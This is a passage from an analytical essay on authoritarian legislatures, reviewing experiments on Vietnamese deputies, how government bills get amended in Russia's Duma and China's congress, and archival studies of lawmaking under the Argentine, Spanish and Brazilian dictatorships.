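| 4 | −0.45 | −4.7 points | −0.21 | −2.0 points |
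| 8 (Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City) | −1.16 | −12.1 points | −0.44 | −5.0 points |

The bottom row contains the article's main finding, a fall of more than 12 points in criticism where subscriptions reached about 8 per 100. It is less than half as large against the longer record. (For that comparison the article's text gives falls of 0.6 questions and 0.8 per cent, which do not match its own coefficients.)

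The lottery assigned web pages at random, but deputies were not randomly assigned to Hanoi or the other city where the estimates are largest. Both cities differ from the rest of Vietnam in many ways besides internet access. Their party secretaries sit in the Politburo, and Malesky and colleagues acknowledge that ambitious local leaders may have told their deputies to keep quiet. The two cities also had few deputies. A province often has 10 to 15, and even if the two cities had 60 between them, fewer than 20 would have received web pages.

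Malesky and colleagues found that the result held when they divided provinces at any cut-off from 4 to 8 subscriptions instead of assuming a straight-line relationship. It did not appear when they replaced internet access with income or with money from Hanoi. When they used the urban share of the population or the share of college students, publicity again reduced the number of questions, but the fall in criticism was not significant. The result therefore seems related to cities, but not necessarily to how many people read the web pages.

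Speeches on bills showed the opposite pattern, as the researchers had predicted. Where subscriptions reached 8 per 100, publicised deputies made about 0.6 more speeches than others. These deputies may have moved their effort from questioning ministers to safer work. This comparison is weaker because, without complete transcripts of earlier debates, the researchers could not compare deputies with their own past behaviour.

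### Who removed the publicised deputies

The publicised deputies were about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to keep their seats at the 2011 election. Nearly all of this gap arose before anyone voted. Party and state bodies renominated about 36 per cent of deputies, and the publicised ones were 9.5 points less likely to be renominated. With a standard error of 5.2 points, this estimate is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Among deputies who did stand again, the publicised ones were 4.6 points less likely to win, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

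Voters had little to do with it. Publicity did not increase turnout, spoiled ballots or confidence in the assembly, and voters rarely remove a Vietnamese deputy in any case. Of every 100 deputies, about 64 did not stand again, some presumably by choice, and only about three stood and lost.

The evidence that officials punished criticism is weaker. A publicised deputy who asked many questions was no less likely to win renomination than one who asked none. The signs of punishment come from the 160 or so deputies who stood again. Each question a publicised deputy had asked was associated with a 3 per cent higher chance of being placed in one of the hardest districts and a drop of nearly 5 percentage points in the chance of promotion, from a baseline of 22 per cent. Among deputies who were not publicised, those who asked questions got slightly easier districts.

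Publicised deputies as a whole, however, stood in easier districts than the others. Malesky and colleagues suggest, with heavy caveats, that officials were rewarding them in advance for staying silent. But if an easy district counts as a reward and a hard one as a punishment, almost any result would fit this kind of explanation. Deputies also chose whether to keep asking questions under publicity, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their careers. The loss of nominations is better evidence than these patterns because it was found by comparing everyone in the original lottery.

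### Anderson's objections

Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank working paper, argues that the same estimates predict a net benefit from publicity. He first objects that the article concentrates on the negative part of the formulas above, which grows with internet access, although each formula begins with a positive number. The estimated effect becomes negative only above about 1.5 internet subscriptions per 100 residents. More than 80 per cent of deputies worked where the formulas predict a positive, though insignificant, effect.

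This is a good objection to any claim that publicity generally silences Vietnamese deputies, but it does not show that publicity helps them speak. The positive estimate is statistically insignificant, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The positive sign also depends partly on using a single earlier session as the baseline. With the five-session average as the baseline, the effect on the number of questions turns negative at about 0.4 subscriptions, well below the national average.

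Publicised deputies lost about 1.2 percentage points of the vote for each question they asked, while other deputies gained 4.8. Malesky and colleagues report the loss as about 6 points, but that is the difference between the two groups.

Anderson's second objection is that internet access, besides measuring how many people could see the scorecards, is itself a form of access to information and is associated with more critical speech. In the article's most fully adjusted estimates, each additional subscription per 100 residents was associated with a rise of 2.85 points in the critical share among untreated deputies and about 1 point among publicised ones. On this reading, deputies in connected provinces were becoming more critical, and the web pages limited that increase for some of them. This still counts against the scorecards, but it also undermines a broader conclusion that openness makes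 deputies conform. However, internet access was not randomly assigned either and may not have caused the criticism.

His third objection is that the two groups differed before the experiment. The publicised deputies had won an average of 71.0 per cent of the vote in 2007, compared with 73.5 per cent for the others, and 64 per cent of them were men, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Their provinces also relied somewhat less on money from the central government. Malesky and Schuler had found that deputies with smaller vote shares and those from less dependent provinces criticise more, so the lottery may have put more of the outspoken deputies in the publicised group.

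Comparing each deputy with his own past removes any permanent difference of this kind, and Malesky and colleagues report that adjusting for the imbalances did not change their conclusions. The imbalance is a greater concern for the 2011 election, because renomination has no earlier value to compare against. A modest imbalance could therefore account for part of an estimate that was only marginally significant.

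Malesky and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. Allowing for the critique, the scorecards did not detectably improve deputies' performance and may have discouraged criticism in the two largest cities. The finding that officials decide who returns to the assembly does not depend on the disputed formulas.

### Telling deputies what their constituents want

In 2018, when the assembly was debating amendments to the education law, Todd, Malesky and colleagues (2021) ran a second experiment, which gave deputies information about the public. They randomly divided deputies into three groups. The first received the opinions of citizens in their province, the second received the opinions of local firms, and the third received only the Communist Party's objectives, which the other two groups also knew.

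The researchers turned opinions from annual surveys into graphics for each province. They then recorded whether deputies felt ready for the debate, whether they spoke and what they talked about. The working paper *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (Malesky, Todd and colleagues, 2019) reports that deputies who had read citizens' opinions were 23 percentage points more likely than the third group to say they felt prepared. They were also 11 points more likely to speak in a closed group meeting, a question session or a debate. Deputies who had read firms' opinions did not differ significantly from the third group on either measure.

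The firms' group suggests that deputies did not speak more merely because someone had handed them material, since the firms' opinions should then have increased speaking too. A direct test of the difference between the two briefed groups would make this comparison more convincing, because the two effects may be similar in size even though only one is statistically significant.

The researchers also varied how many deputies they briefed in each province. Deputies briefed on citizens' opinions spoke more when more of their provincial colleagues had the same information, perhaps because it is safer to raise a point that others will support. The researchers found little sign that these deputies passed the information on to colleagues who had not received it. The evidence on what deputies said is weaker and is mixed, according to the summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials.

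This experiment suggests that some deputies do not know what people want, whereas theories that rulers use legislatures to gather information usually assume that deputies know but are afraid to say it. The ruler would gain little from hearing deputies repeat a survey that his officials could read themselves, but a deputy who raises it in public can press a minister to respond. Nobody can tell whether the briefings changed any votes, because the votes are secret. The party had also invited debate on education, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

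### Voters or the party

The working paper largely ruled out elections as the reason deputies responded to citizens, but a third experiment, before the 2021 election, found the opposite. Malesky, Todd and Tran (*Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, 2022) again gave deputies information about their constituents' preferences. They reminded some that the coming election would be competitive, and others that a central decree required the assembly's work to reflect what constituents wanted. Informed deputies spoke more, both on the floor and in closed meetings, but only if they had also been reminded of the election. The reminder about the decree had virtually no effect.

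These results may mean that deputies care more about voters than about the party, but there are other possible explanations. Deputies may have known the decree already, in which case a reminder would change nothing even if they took the decree seriously. Officials also partly determine how competitive an election is, because they choose the candidates and decide who faces whom, so a deputy who worries about losing may be worrying about the electoral commission rather than voters. Each briefed group had only about 78 members, so the estimates are unlikely to be precise.

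All three experiments predate the assembly elected in 2021. The scorecard results are the hardest to apply to deputies in 2026 because they date from a time when the average province had little more than one internet subscription per 100 residents. At 30 subscriptions per 100, the formula would predict that publicity makes each deputy ask five fewer questions, which is impossible because deputies ask fewer than one on average. Wider internet access could have made deputies in the provinces go quiet too if Hanoi's deputies did so because people read the web pages, but the rest of the country may never have been affected if the cause was the ambitions of Hanoi's party leaders.

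## What happens to bills in Russia and China

The experiments in Vietnam recorded what deputies said, but votes were secret, so researchers could not tell whether this affected the laws. Researchers can also look for influence by comparing a government's bill with the law the legislature passes. If deputies only approve what they receive, the two texts should be the same.

Ben Noble made this comparison for Russia's State Duma in *Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble 2020). He argues that government bills change because members of the executive are still disputing them, often through deputies. His data cover 837 bills that the president or the government submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. In those years the ruling party, United Russia, held a majority in the Duma, and hardly any government bills failed.

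### How much the bills changed

A bill goes through three readings in the Duma. At the first, deputies approve its basic idea, or "concept". At the second, the responsible committee recommends which amendments to accept, and the full chamber votes. At the third, the rules allow only minor legal and technical corrections. Noble compared the submitted text with the final law, so his figures don't show how much changed at each reading, but under the rules nearly all the changes should come at the second.

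The simplest measure of how much a bill changes is its length. Noble's Oxford thesis, *Rethinking ‘Rubber Stamps’* (2015), covers 1,150 executive bills that became law between 2003 and 2013, including the 837. In the Duma, 89 per cent of them grew longer. Half grew by at least 19 per cent, and the average increase was much higher, at 69 per cent, because a few bills grew enormously. In June 2013, for example, the government introduced a two-page bill on the fee for registering an aircraft. By October it had 65 pages and also amended tax, customs and central banking law.

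Comparing the length of the draft with that of the law misses any change that leaves the number of words the same, so Noble also counted how often each word appeared in the two texts and added up the differences. Noble warns that this measure shows how much of the text changed, not how much the change mattered. Raising a fine from 100 roubles to 900 barely changes the total, while a new chapter of routine definitions could add thousands of words to it.

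The average increase in bills' length rose from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 85 per cent in 2013, while Russia was becoming more authoritarian. If independent deputies had been responsible for the amendments, one would expect the increase to shrink. The median increase rose less, from about 14 per cent in 2003, under the Duma elected in 1999, to about 21 per cent under the one elected in 2011. Much of the rise in the average therefore came from a small number of bills that became much longer.

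Bills seem to be commonly amended in other authoritarian states too. In an article for The Conversation, Noble describes OECD data on how budgets pass through the legislatures of 33 non-democratic states. About three quarters of the states that supplied data reported that spending figures changed while the budget was in the legislature.

### Who was behind the amendments

The Duma's committees publish tables that name the official sponsor of each amendment. Noble found that these names were a poor guide to who wanted the change. A senior committee official told him in 2013 that the government sometimes instructs committees to insert amendments under deputies' names. In one case the government proposed removing several parts of its own bill on military service, yet every successful amendment at the second reading was listed under a deputy's name.

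A Russian deputy may sponsor a bill that was a ministry's idea. The reverse can happen in Britain, where ministers may propose changes that came from legislators. Noble cites work by Meg Russell and colleagues on twelve government bills, in which ministers proposed fewer than a fifth of the amendments but almost 94 per cent of those that passed. Most of the ministers' amendments had little substance, but the substantive ones usually followed pressure from members of parliament.

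Noble followed individual bills through transcripts, committee papers, press reports and interviews in Moscow. He found several reasons why ministers amend bills that the cabinet has already approved. Before the government submits a bill, the ministries concerned have to agree on it, in a procedure called *soglasovanie*. When the government is in a hurry, it may submit the bill before they have finished arguing. A minister whose colleagues left him out of the discussion may learn of a bill only when it reaches the Duma. He can then try to change it at the second reading. Parties in democratic coalitions similarly use parliament to keep watch on one another's ministers.

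A ministry can also avoid *soglasovanie* altogether by having deputies propose its bills and amendments, which then do not need other ministries' consent. When the energy and finance ministries could not agree on how to tax oil, the energy ministry's version reached the Duma as a bill from the regional legislature of Khanty-Mansiysk. In 2015 the communications ministry planned to have deputies amend the government's own bill on the postal service. Opponents elsewhere in the executive can still attack such a proposal once they see it.

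These disputes also cause delays that can be mistaken for parliamentary scrutiny. In April 2014 Andrei Belousov, then an aide to President Vladimir Putin, reported on 39 overdue bills from a programme to improve conditions for business. Eight were stuck in the Duma, mostly because the government had not yet submitted its own amendments.

Noble also looked for deputies' influence across the full set of bills. If deputies were behind the amendments, the bills they discussed most should have changed most. He measured discussion by the length of the web page of each bill's floor transcripts, and compared this with how many days the bill took to become law. The table shows how much more the text changed when either measure was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the draft's length.

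| Measure | 2003–2007 (313 bills) | 2008–2013 (837 bills) |
|---|---|---|
| Days taken to become law | 19% more change | 44% more change |
| Discussion on the floor | 27% more change | No significant relationship |

Noble takes the last cell as a sign that deputies' activity stopped mattering once Russia had become authoritarian, but the later estimate is still positive. Going by the rounded figures in the thesis, its margin of error includes the earlier estimate, so the relationship may not have changed. The transcripts also leave out committee meetings, where Noble concedes deputies might still have had influence. The case studies are better evidence for his argument than the regression.

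### Putin's bill on tax crimes

In 2011, President Dmitry Medvedev introduced a reform that let only tax inspectors open tax evasion cases, hoping to stop corrupt police and investigators from extorting money from businesses. By October 2013, Putin was president again and Medvedev was his prime minister. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls to Restore Tax Fraud Investigative Authority to Power Ministries* (2013), Putin sent the Duma a bill to reverse the reform, arguing that it had led to delays and many unsolved cases.

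Medvedev's government had already rejected the proposal. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni, 2020) summarises Noble's account of the case, in which the government did not learn that Putin supported the proposal until he sent it to the legislature himself.

The government then fought the bill. In November a senior official told the newspaper Vedomosti that ministers would consider how to "torpedo" it. Medvedev criticised it in public, which he rarely did with Putin's proposals. The heads of the main business associations also objected, and signed a joint appeal with Boris Titov, the official who represents business interests to the state (*Business Leaders Ask Putin to Review Tax Case Authority*, The Moscow Times). On 25 November Putin offered a compromise, which Medetsky (2013) describes in *Outcry Prompts Putin Compromise Offer on Tax Investigation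 Bill* as an attempt to calm the business community.

By June 2014 the draft was milder. A suspect who paid the tax, the penalties and the interest could avoid prosecution, and investigators had to consult the tax authorities on how much he owed. Mikhail Mishustin, the head of the tax service, explained these changes to Putin. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Blesses Plan to Unleash Investigators on Tax Evaders* (2014), Putin replied, "Good, finish your proposal and we will ask the Duma to support it." The bill later became law.

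Putin evidently did not expect the Duma to refuse. The president, his officials and business had negotiated the terms, and the deputies' job was to approve them. But the bill spent at least eight months in the Duma, and its opponents used that time. Williamson and Magaloni see this as a form of power-sharing, because the legislative process lets powerful officials find out what their colleagues are doing, slow it down and amend it. This fits Boix and Svolik's theory that allies need a way to monitor the ruler, except that the allies here were ministers rather than deputies.

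The case fits Noble's argument well, though not perfectly. Business leaders and the government were on the same side, so it is hard to say which of them Putin was giving way to. If it was business, the dispute extended beyond the executive.

Businesses often fare worse. Alexander Shokhin, who led one of the associations that signed the appeal, once complained to Putin that officials would consult his members on a bill before its first reading and that the text would then change significantly at the second. Ministries settle their differences at that stage, and outsiders lose track of the bill.

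### The case for deputies' influence

Gerrit Krol thinks Russian deputies have some influence of their own. In *Legislators and Parties in Authoritarian Systems*, Krol (2015) argues that deputies have little reason to stay loyal to a party that never helps them achieve anything. A ruling party should therefore support its members' proposals, and give the most support to those who have been loyal.

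In a later article, Krol examined votes in the Duma and a random selection of amendments to government bills. He found that amendments were numerous and often substantial, and that loyal deputies received more support for their proposals. Success was mostly limited to United Russia. On this account, influence over the details of laws is a reward for cooperation, like the business gains that come with a seat.

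Krol and Noble agree that government bills change a great deal but disagree about whose ideas the changes are. Krol acknowledged in his thesis that parliamentary records usually show who proposed something, but not on whose behalf. A ministry that needed a deputy to carry its amendment would probably choose a loyal member of United Russia, and the amendment would then be likely to pass. Krol would therefore find that loyal deputies had more success with amendments even if none of the ideas came from deputies. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find substantial amendments that passed without any ministry or presidential official asking for them.

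Deputies are most likely to influence a bill in committee, but even there the decisions may already have been made. Gennady Gudkov, then a deputy for A Just Russia, described a committee meeting on a new police law where the amendments had already been sorted into those to approve and those to reject. The chairman explained that he had agreed on the list with the Kremlin and the government.

Krol's theory still has an advantage over Noble's, which does little to explain why deputies agree to introduce other people's amendments. Noble admits that it is hard to work out whose interests a particular deputy represents and how he might be compensated.

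### The Duma in more recent years

Vyacheslav Volodin, a former senior official in Putin's administration, became speaker in October 2016 and promised a more assertive Duma. He questioned ministers sharply and complained when the government added unrelated matters to bills at the second reading. In *Volodin's Duma*, Noble calls much of this political theatre because it did not seriously endanger the government's programme.

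In November 2019, for example, deputies surprised the press by criticising a government bill that would make one bank, Promsvyazbank, the main lender to the arms industry. The finance ministry had drafted the bill on Putin's orders. The defence ministry and Rostec, a large state corporation, opposed it, and the deputies' criticism reflected that dispute. Volodin objected in public to ministries bringing their quarrels into the Duma, but Noble points out that Volodin could gain from them, because he learned who was fighting whom and could offer to mediate.

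When the executive was united, the Duma moved quickly. Putin's bill on organised crime passed its first reading on 21 February 2019 and its third on 14 March, with no votes against.

Noble and Krol's figures all predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but a bill from 2026 suggests that government-backed bills still change as they pass through parliament. It would impose restrictions, such as frozen assets and blocked bank transfers, on Russians abroad who are evading a sentence. According to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma takes up bill to freeze assets, block bank transfers* (2026), it passed its first reading in December 2025 and was originally meant to take effect on 1 March 2026. It was still waiting for its second reading in late July, when a committee approved amendments intended to make punishment "inevitable". Amnesty International thought that appeals to parliament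 were unlikely to stop it.

Russia elected a new Duma in September 2026. If Noble is right, the result should make little difference to how often bills change, because ministries can work through any cooperative deputy. If Krol is right, it matters more who sits in the ruling party's group and how loyal they have been.

### Ministries and deputies in China

Few deputies in authoritarian states have the means to write laws by themselves. Williamson and Magaloni used expert ratings of legislatures between 1946 and 2010 and found that deputies had paid staff with policy expertise in just under a third of the years. A ministry has the lawyers and data that deputies lack, but it may need a deputy to raise its proposal.

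Lü, Liu and Li (2020) studied this exchange in Chinese education policy, covering both the National People's Congress and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time. As Williamson and Magaloni summarise it, powerful government agencies use much weaker deputies as proxies. The deputies form coalitions, then draft and submit proposals that reflect the agencies' aims. A coalition is useful even if its proposal never comes to a vote, because it shows the party leadership how strongly part of the elite wants the change.

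This complicates the idea that rulers learn from deputies what citizens want. A deputy who asks for more money for rural schools may be passing on a request from parents in his district or from an education official, and the text of the proposal may be identical in either case. The leadership learns something both ways, but in the second case the information comes from its own bureaucracy.

Rory Truex found in 2016 that Chinese deputies reflect public opinion on everyday matters but avoid political reform. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he called this "representation within bounds". He said the deputies are party loyalists who can represent citizens on only a small set of issues. He also thought the congress had lost some of its role. Its 2023 session lasted eight and a half days, and he doubted that some 3,000 people could meaningfully debate roughly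 a hundred decisions in that time.

Most of the conflict over a Chinese law takes place before that session, or before the congress's Standing Committee votes. Laws often miss the dates set in the official legislative plan. In a 2020 article, Truex attributed some of these delays to government bodies fighting over jurisdiction, as he found in food policy, where several agencies had a stake. Sudden public attention can make the leadership more willing and able to settle such a dispute. A near-unanimous vote may therefore follow a long argument that deputies had no power to resolve.

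Appointments follow a similar order. Ling Li, a specialist on Chinese politics, said in the same interview that the leadership had probably begun choosing state officeholders a year before the deputies elected them.

### Changing a bill and refusing the ruler

The best-known exception to the congress's near-unanimity is its April 1992 vote on the Three Gorges Dam, a vast hydroelectric project on the Yangtze river. About a third of the deputies voted against it, abstained or did not vote, but the project needed only a majority and passed. Construction began in 1994, and more than a million people eventually had to move. The vote showed that many deputies were willing to withhold their support in front of the leadership. Vietnam's deputies went further in 2010, when they rejected their government's plan for a high-speed railway.

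A legislature can therefore dissent without changing anything, as China's did in 1992, while in Russia bills change a great deal even though deputies hardly dissent. Neither is a check on the ruler, which would require someone to stop a measure he still wanted. The tax-crimes bill comes closest, because Putin wanted it and it became law in a milder form than he had submitted. But he agreed to the concessions, and the opponents who won them were a prime minister, officials and business leaders with influence of their own. Deputies who had only their seats probably could not have won them.

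When the Duma was much freer, it voted down a bill on helping people who were drunk. Boris Yeltsin's government introduced the bill in April 1996. Deputies at first resisted putting it on the agenda, and one Communist complained that they were drowning in rubbish. The health committee recommended rejecting it because it would not solve the problem it addressed. In September 1997 only 32 per cent of deputies voted for it.

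Noble examined the 39 executive bills that failed between 2008 and 2013 and found none that deputies had defeated because they opposed the policy. In most cases the executive had moved the idea into another bill. One of the 39 bills was Medvedev's plan for electing the Duma, which Putin replaced with his own after returning to the presidency. The deputies who objected to some of the bills were loyal to the regime, and their objections concerned points of law or parliamentary etiquette. Noble could not tell from his records whether the executive had held back other bills because it expected trouble.

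## Archives of past dictatorships in Argentina, Brazil and Spain

Noble could not see which bills Russian officials had dropped instead of sending to the Duma. Once a dictatorship has fallen, researchers can sometimes find this out from its archives. A government gazette contains only the laws that passed, but an archive may also hold the bills that somebody stopped, along with earlier drafts and memos from the arguments over them.

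Alejandro Bonvecchi and Emilia Simison have used archives to study Argentina's last military dictatorship (1976–83), Brazil's (1964–85) and Franco's regime in Spain. They began with Argentina, which had recently declassified the complete files of the body that reviewed the dictatorship's laws. The files take up 36 metres of shelving and cover some 2,100 bills. According to *Una dictadura sin centro* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2017), each bill has its own folder, from the first memo by a ministry or interest group to the final recommendation. Earlier historians had relied on interviews, the press and a few secret documents. Simison was taught at school in Argentina that the junta made all the decisions, according to *New views of autocracy emerge from historic archives* (ScienceBlog).

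Even these files are an incomplete record of influence, since they leave out any idea that a minister never wrote down because he expected a refusal.

### Factions and the strength of a legislature

In *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, Bonvecchi and Simison explain a legislature's strength by the factions inside the ruling group. A faction's strength comes from its unity and from what they call embeddedness, which means belonging to an organisation with its own resources and careers to offer. The air force, for example, has its own aircraft, and its officers get their promotions from other air force officers.

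If several factions are strong in both ways, none can impose its will without risking retaliation by force, so they share executive power and set up a legislature that all of them have to go through. Bonvecchi and Simison call this a reviser legislature. It amends and rejects a significant share of the executive's bills and can block or reverse policies the ruler wants. If one faction outweighs the rest, the result is a notary legislature, which may amend the executive's bills but rarely rejects them. If the balance keeps changing, the legislature moves between the two types.

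The theory applies Boix and Svolik's idea, that allies restrain a ruler only if they could credibly turn against him, to individual bills.

### Argentina: nine officers and every law

After the coup of March 1976, the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force governed together as a junta. All three had to be present for a decision. Two votes were enough on most matters, but appointing or removing the president or changing the regime's basic rules required unanimity. The three services also divided the ministries equally among themselves. General José Villarreal, who worked in the presidency until 1978, later said that ministers in fact took their orders from their own service's commander. *Law-Making and Federalism in Argentina's Last Dictatorship* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2020) quotes him from an oral history archive.

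Argentina's junta closed Congress and replaced it with a Legislative Advisory Commission of nine senior officers, three from each service. Each service's high command chose its three members and could replace them at will. Mid-ranking officers staffed eight subcommittees, and each service controlled about a third of the subcommittees. The president could not legislate by decree, so every law had to pass through the commission, apart from the repressive laws the junta imposed at the time of the coup.

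Members of the commission could not introduce bills, which came from the president, the ministers and the three high commands. The commission had to classify every bill that arrived. It sent minor ones straight on for approval and kept those of "significant importance" for study. A subcommittee had 20 to 30 days to report on such a bill, and the nine officers then had 30 to 40 days to make a recommendation by majority vote, though a dissenting service could prolong the process. Any member could propose any amendment. If the president disagreed with the recommendation, the junta decided.

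The commission's role was formally advisory, but the junta accepted 82 per cent of its recommendations on important bills. Bonvecchi and Simison reason that overruling it could have led to deadlock, because the same three services were represented in both bodies.

About 23 per cent of the Argentine executive's bills never became law. The average for authoritarian regimes between 1969 and 1999 was 8 per cent, according to a count by Sebastián Saiegh. The Argentine figure was about 12 per cent under General Leopoldo Galtieri, who was occupied with the Falklands war, and at least 21 per cent under each of the other presidents.

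Bonvecchi and Simison earlier described all 23 per cent as rejected. Simison (2023), in *Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia*, reports that the commission explicitly rejected only 3 per cent. The other 20 points include bills that it sent back, asked the executive to withdraw or never classified. Some of these bills may have failed for reasons unrelated to the commission, so 23 per cent is an upper limit on its refusals. Counting only formal rejections, however, would miss most of the commission's influence.

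The commission also suggested changes to about 49 per cent of bills. In March 1979, for example, the government of General Jorge Videla proposed a new way of sharing tax revenue with the provinces. The provincial governors, also military officers, objected in letters and meetings. The commission rejected a crucial part of the bill, and the final law left it out (Bonvecchi and Simison 2026, *Legislating with the autocrat?*).

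The services fought hardest over how money and power were divided among the provinces and between them and the national government. Later laws under the same regime modified 29 per cent of the 155 bills that affected this division, compared with 6 per cent of all bills. A faction that lost could evidently contest the issue again.

The economic team's haste is further evidence that the commission mattered. The team pushed its first package of policies through in the regime's first month, before the commission had formed. It would have had little reason to hurry if it had expected the commission to be a rubber stamp.

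The commission was selective about whom it heard. A law deregulating rents passed almost unchanged in 1976, and Simison found no sign in the files that any interest group took part. But a banking law became one of the most debated bills of the period. Interest groups wrote to the commission and met its members, some after learning about the bill from the press. The commission then made substantial changes, several against the economic team's wishes.

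### Was the commission a legislature?

The archive shows that the commission's officers argued over bills for weeks, although Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, in its own history, describes the commission as issuing rules "without debate or representation". The Chamber is right about the lack of representation, since nobody elected the officers and they owed their seats to their commanders.

Simison counts the commission as a legislature because it had formal legislative powers and the regime's rules allowed no law without it. The definition is reasonable, but it puts nine officers in the same category as an elected parliament. One could equally describe the commission as a committee where three armed services settled their disputes, much as Russian ministries do in the Duma. The main difference from Russia is that each Argentine service held its own seats and didn't need a deputy to represent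 it.

The label matters less for explaining what enables an approval body to refuse. The officers were formally easy to dismiss, but the high commands were divided into factions, and purging a delegation could upset the balance within a service. The officers' protection came from these divisions outside the commission.

The regime still murdered thousands of people, and the commission merely ratified the repressive laws that the junta had imposed at the start. The military also disagreed about how to escape punishment. In *El complejo escenario de la disolución del poder militar en la Argentina*, Marina Franco uses junta documents found in 2013 to study the amnesty that the armed forces granted themselves in 1983. She concludes that the main obstacle to the law seems to have been conflict within the military, not civilian opposition.

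The three-way division was interrupted once, from 1 July to 21 September 1982, when the junta dissolved after the defeat in the Falklands and the army ruled alone, controlling every subcommittee. The theory predicts fewer refusals and amendments in those twelve weeks. This would be a good test because the commission and its procedures stayed in place while the balance of power changed, but a small one because the commission received only about five or six bills a week on average. The rates for each presidency can't show whether the prediction holds, because the twelve weeks were only the start of General Reynaldo Bignone's term.

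### Spain: amendments as a warning

Franco's coalition included officers, Catholics, monarchists, technocrats, traditionalists and members of the Falange, Spain's fascist party. According to Carolina Perez Quiroga's (2026) review of the book in the journal of Argentina's political science association, only the faction led by Franco was consistently united and well embedded. He could legislate by decree and often did, although the regime's laws required him to send bills on certain subjects to its parliament, the Cortes. He never needed to dissolve the Cortes or purge its members.

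In November 1957 Franco's government sent the Cortes a bill to overhaul the rules on central taxation and spending. Deputies proposed 44 amendments. Franco refused most of them, and the bill became law essentially as he had submitted it. Bonvecchi and Simison introduce their theory by contrasting this case with the Argentine bill of 1979. Members in both countries objected to a bill about public money, but only in Argentina could their objections prevail.

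Bonvecchi and Simison (2022), in *Lawmaking in personalist dictatorships*, found that Franco's Cortes intervened in only some bills and rarely rejected any, but that amendments made a bill less likely to become law. They argue that Franco learned from amendments which of his supporters were unhappy, and could then abandon the bill before opposition to it grew.

This is some of the best evidence for the information theory, though the information is mostly about the regime's own elite rather than what citizens wanted. It also differs from what Noble found in Russia, where bills changed a lot before they passed.

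I find the statistical link easier to accept than the explanation for it.

Divisions in the cabinet could also explain the link between amendments and failed bills. A bill that divided ministers would probably have attracted more amendments in the Cortes, and it would have been more likely to fail even without them. Cabinet meetings were confidential, so researchers cannot check how divided ministers were before a bill reached the Cortes. Franco also chose which bills to send there instead of issuing them as decrees, and he may have sent the ones he was less sure about.

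### The Cortes votes for its own abolition

Franco died in November 1975. On 18 November 1976 the Cortes passed the Law for Political Reform by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions. The bill, from Adolfo Suárez's government, would replace the Cortes with a two-chamber parliament elected by universal suffrage. The deputies owed their seats to the dictatorship's system of appointments and restricted elections. Voters approved the bill in a referendum the following month, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

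One explanation is procedural. In October 1976 the president of the Cortes, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, used his powers to change the rules for urgent bills, in an order printed in the Cortes Españolas' *BOCE 1532* (1976). The urgent procedure let the reform avoid a long committee stage, where its opponents could have delayed or dismantled it. Deputies then voted aloud, by name, so anyone who opposed the government did so in public.

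Another explanation is that the government bargained. Conservative deputies close to Alianza Popular, a new party of former Francoist ministers, feared that pure proportional representation would hurt them. The government accepted limits on it, and most of these deputies voted yes. Many deputies also held state jobs or hoped to stand for the new parliament, so blocking the reform might have hurt their prospects more than losing their seats in the old one.

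Other members may have voted for the bill out of obedience. King Juan Carlos, whom Franco had chosen as his successor, supported it, and the Cortes had spent more than thirty years approving what the head of state wanted. The vote fits the idea of a notary legislature, since the Cortes approved the government's bill even though it abolished the Cortes. But the concession on the electoral system suggests that the government was not certain of the result. The 425 members who voted in favor could have had any mixture of these motives.

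### Brazil: a Congress that tested the limits

Brazil's military kept an elected Congress after its coup in 1964. When Congress obstructed the military's programme, the regime abolished the existing parties in 1965 and created two new ones, ARENA to support the government and the MDB to oppose it. The president could remove members, and over the course of the dictatorship the executive expelled 186 deputies and 9 senators in 22 purges. Most of those expelled belonged to the opposition.

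Bonvecchi and Simison treat Brazil, where hardliners and moderates competed within the armed forces, as the case of unstable factions. According to Perez Quiroga, Congress could frustrate tax policies and force constitutional changes when the officers in government were less united and less embedded. When the officers were stronger, they purged or closed Congress.

In the most famous refusal, on 12 December 1968, the lower house voted 216 to 141 to keep the immunity of Marcio Moreira Alves, the deputy whom the military wanted to prosecute for a speech. ARENA, the government's party, held about two thirds of the seats, so dozens of its deputies must have voted against the government. Scott Desposato told Jensen that the session ended with deputies spontaneously singing the national anthem.

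The next day the government issued Institutional Act Number Five. Institutional acts were orders the military used to override the constitution, and this one let the president close Congress, remove elected politicians and suspend citizens' political rights. He closed Congress at once. The formal closure lasted about ten months, until the military recalled the deputies in October 1969 to approve a new president. But the most repressive years of the regime followed.

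A simple version of the theory does not fully explain the refusal. Divisions among the officers may have encouraged deputies to defy them, as Bonvecchi and Simison would expect. But the vote also gave the hardliners a reason to take control, so Congress may have changed the balance of factions as well as reflected it. Legislators can also refuse because they misjudge how strong the ruler is.

Brazil's Congress became bolder again after the opposition gained seats in the 1974 elections, and the regime punished legislators less harshly. Desposato notes that legislators rebelled more over bills on sharing revenue with states and cities than over bills on political freedom. Argentina's officers also argued over revenue sharing.

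The next table compares the two military regimes, using Simison's figures.

| | Argentina, 1976–83 | Brazil, 1964–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The high commands | Voters, in restricted elections |
| Could members introduce bills? | No | Yes |
| Could the president legislate by decree? | No | Yes |
| Executive bills that never became law | 23% | 8% |
| Executive bills explicitly rejected | 3% | 1.35% |
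| Executive bills with suggested changes | 49% | 43% |

The Brazilian figures leave out decrees. Presidents issued about 118 decree-laws for every 100 bills they sent to Congress. If 8 of those 100 bills failed, the executive lost only 8 of 218 measures, or under 4 per cent. But a president who expected opposition in Congress could issue a decree instead of sending a bill, so the 8 per cent may understate how much Congress disagreed with him. Presidents could also veto changes Congress made to their bills. They vetoed 6 per cent of these bills, usually in part, and Congress overturned only a tenth of the vetoes.

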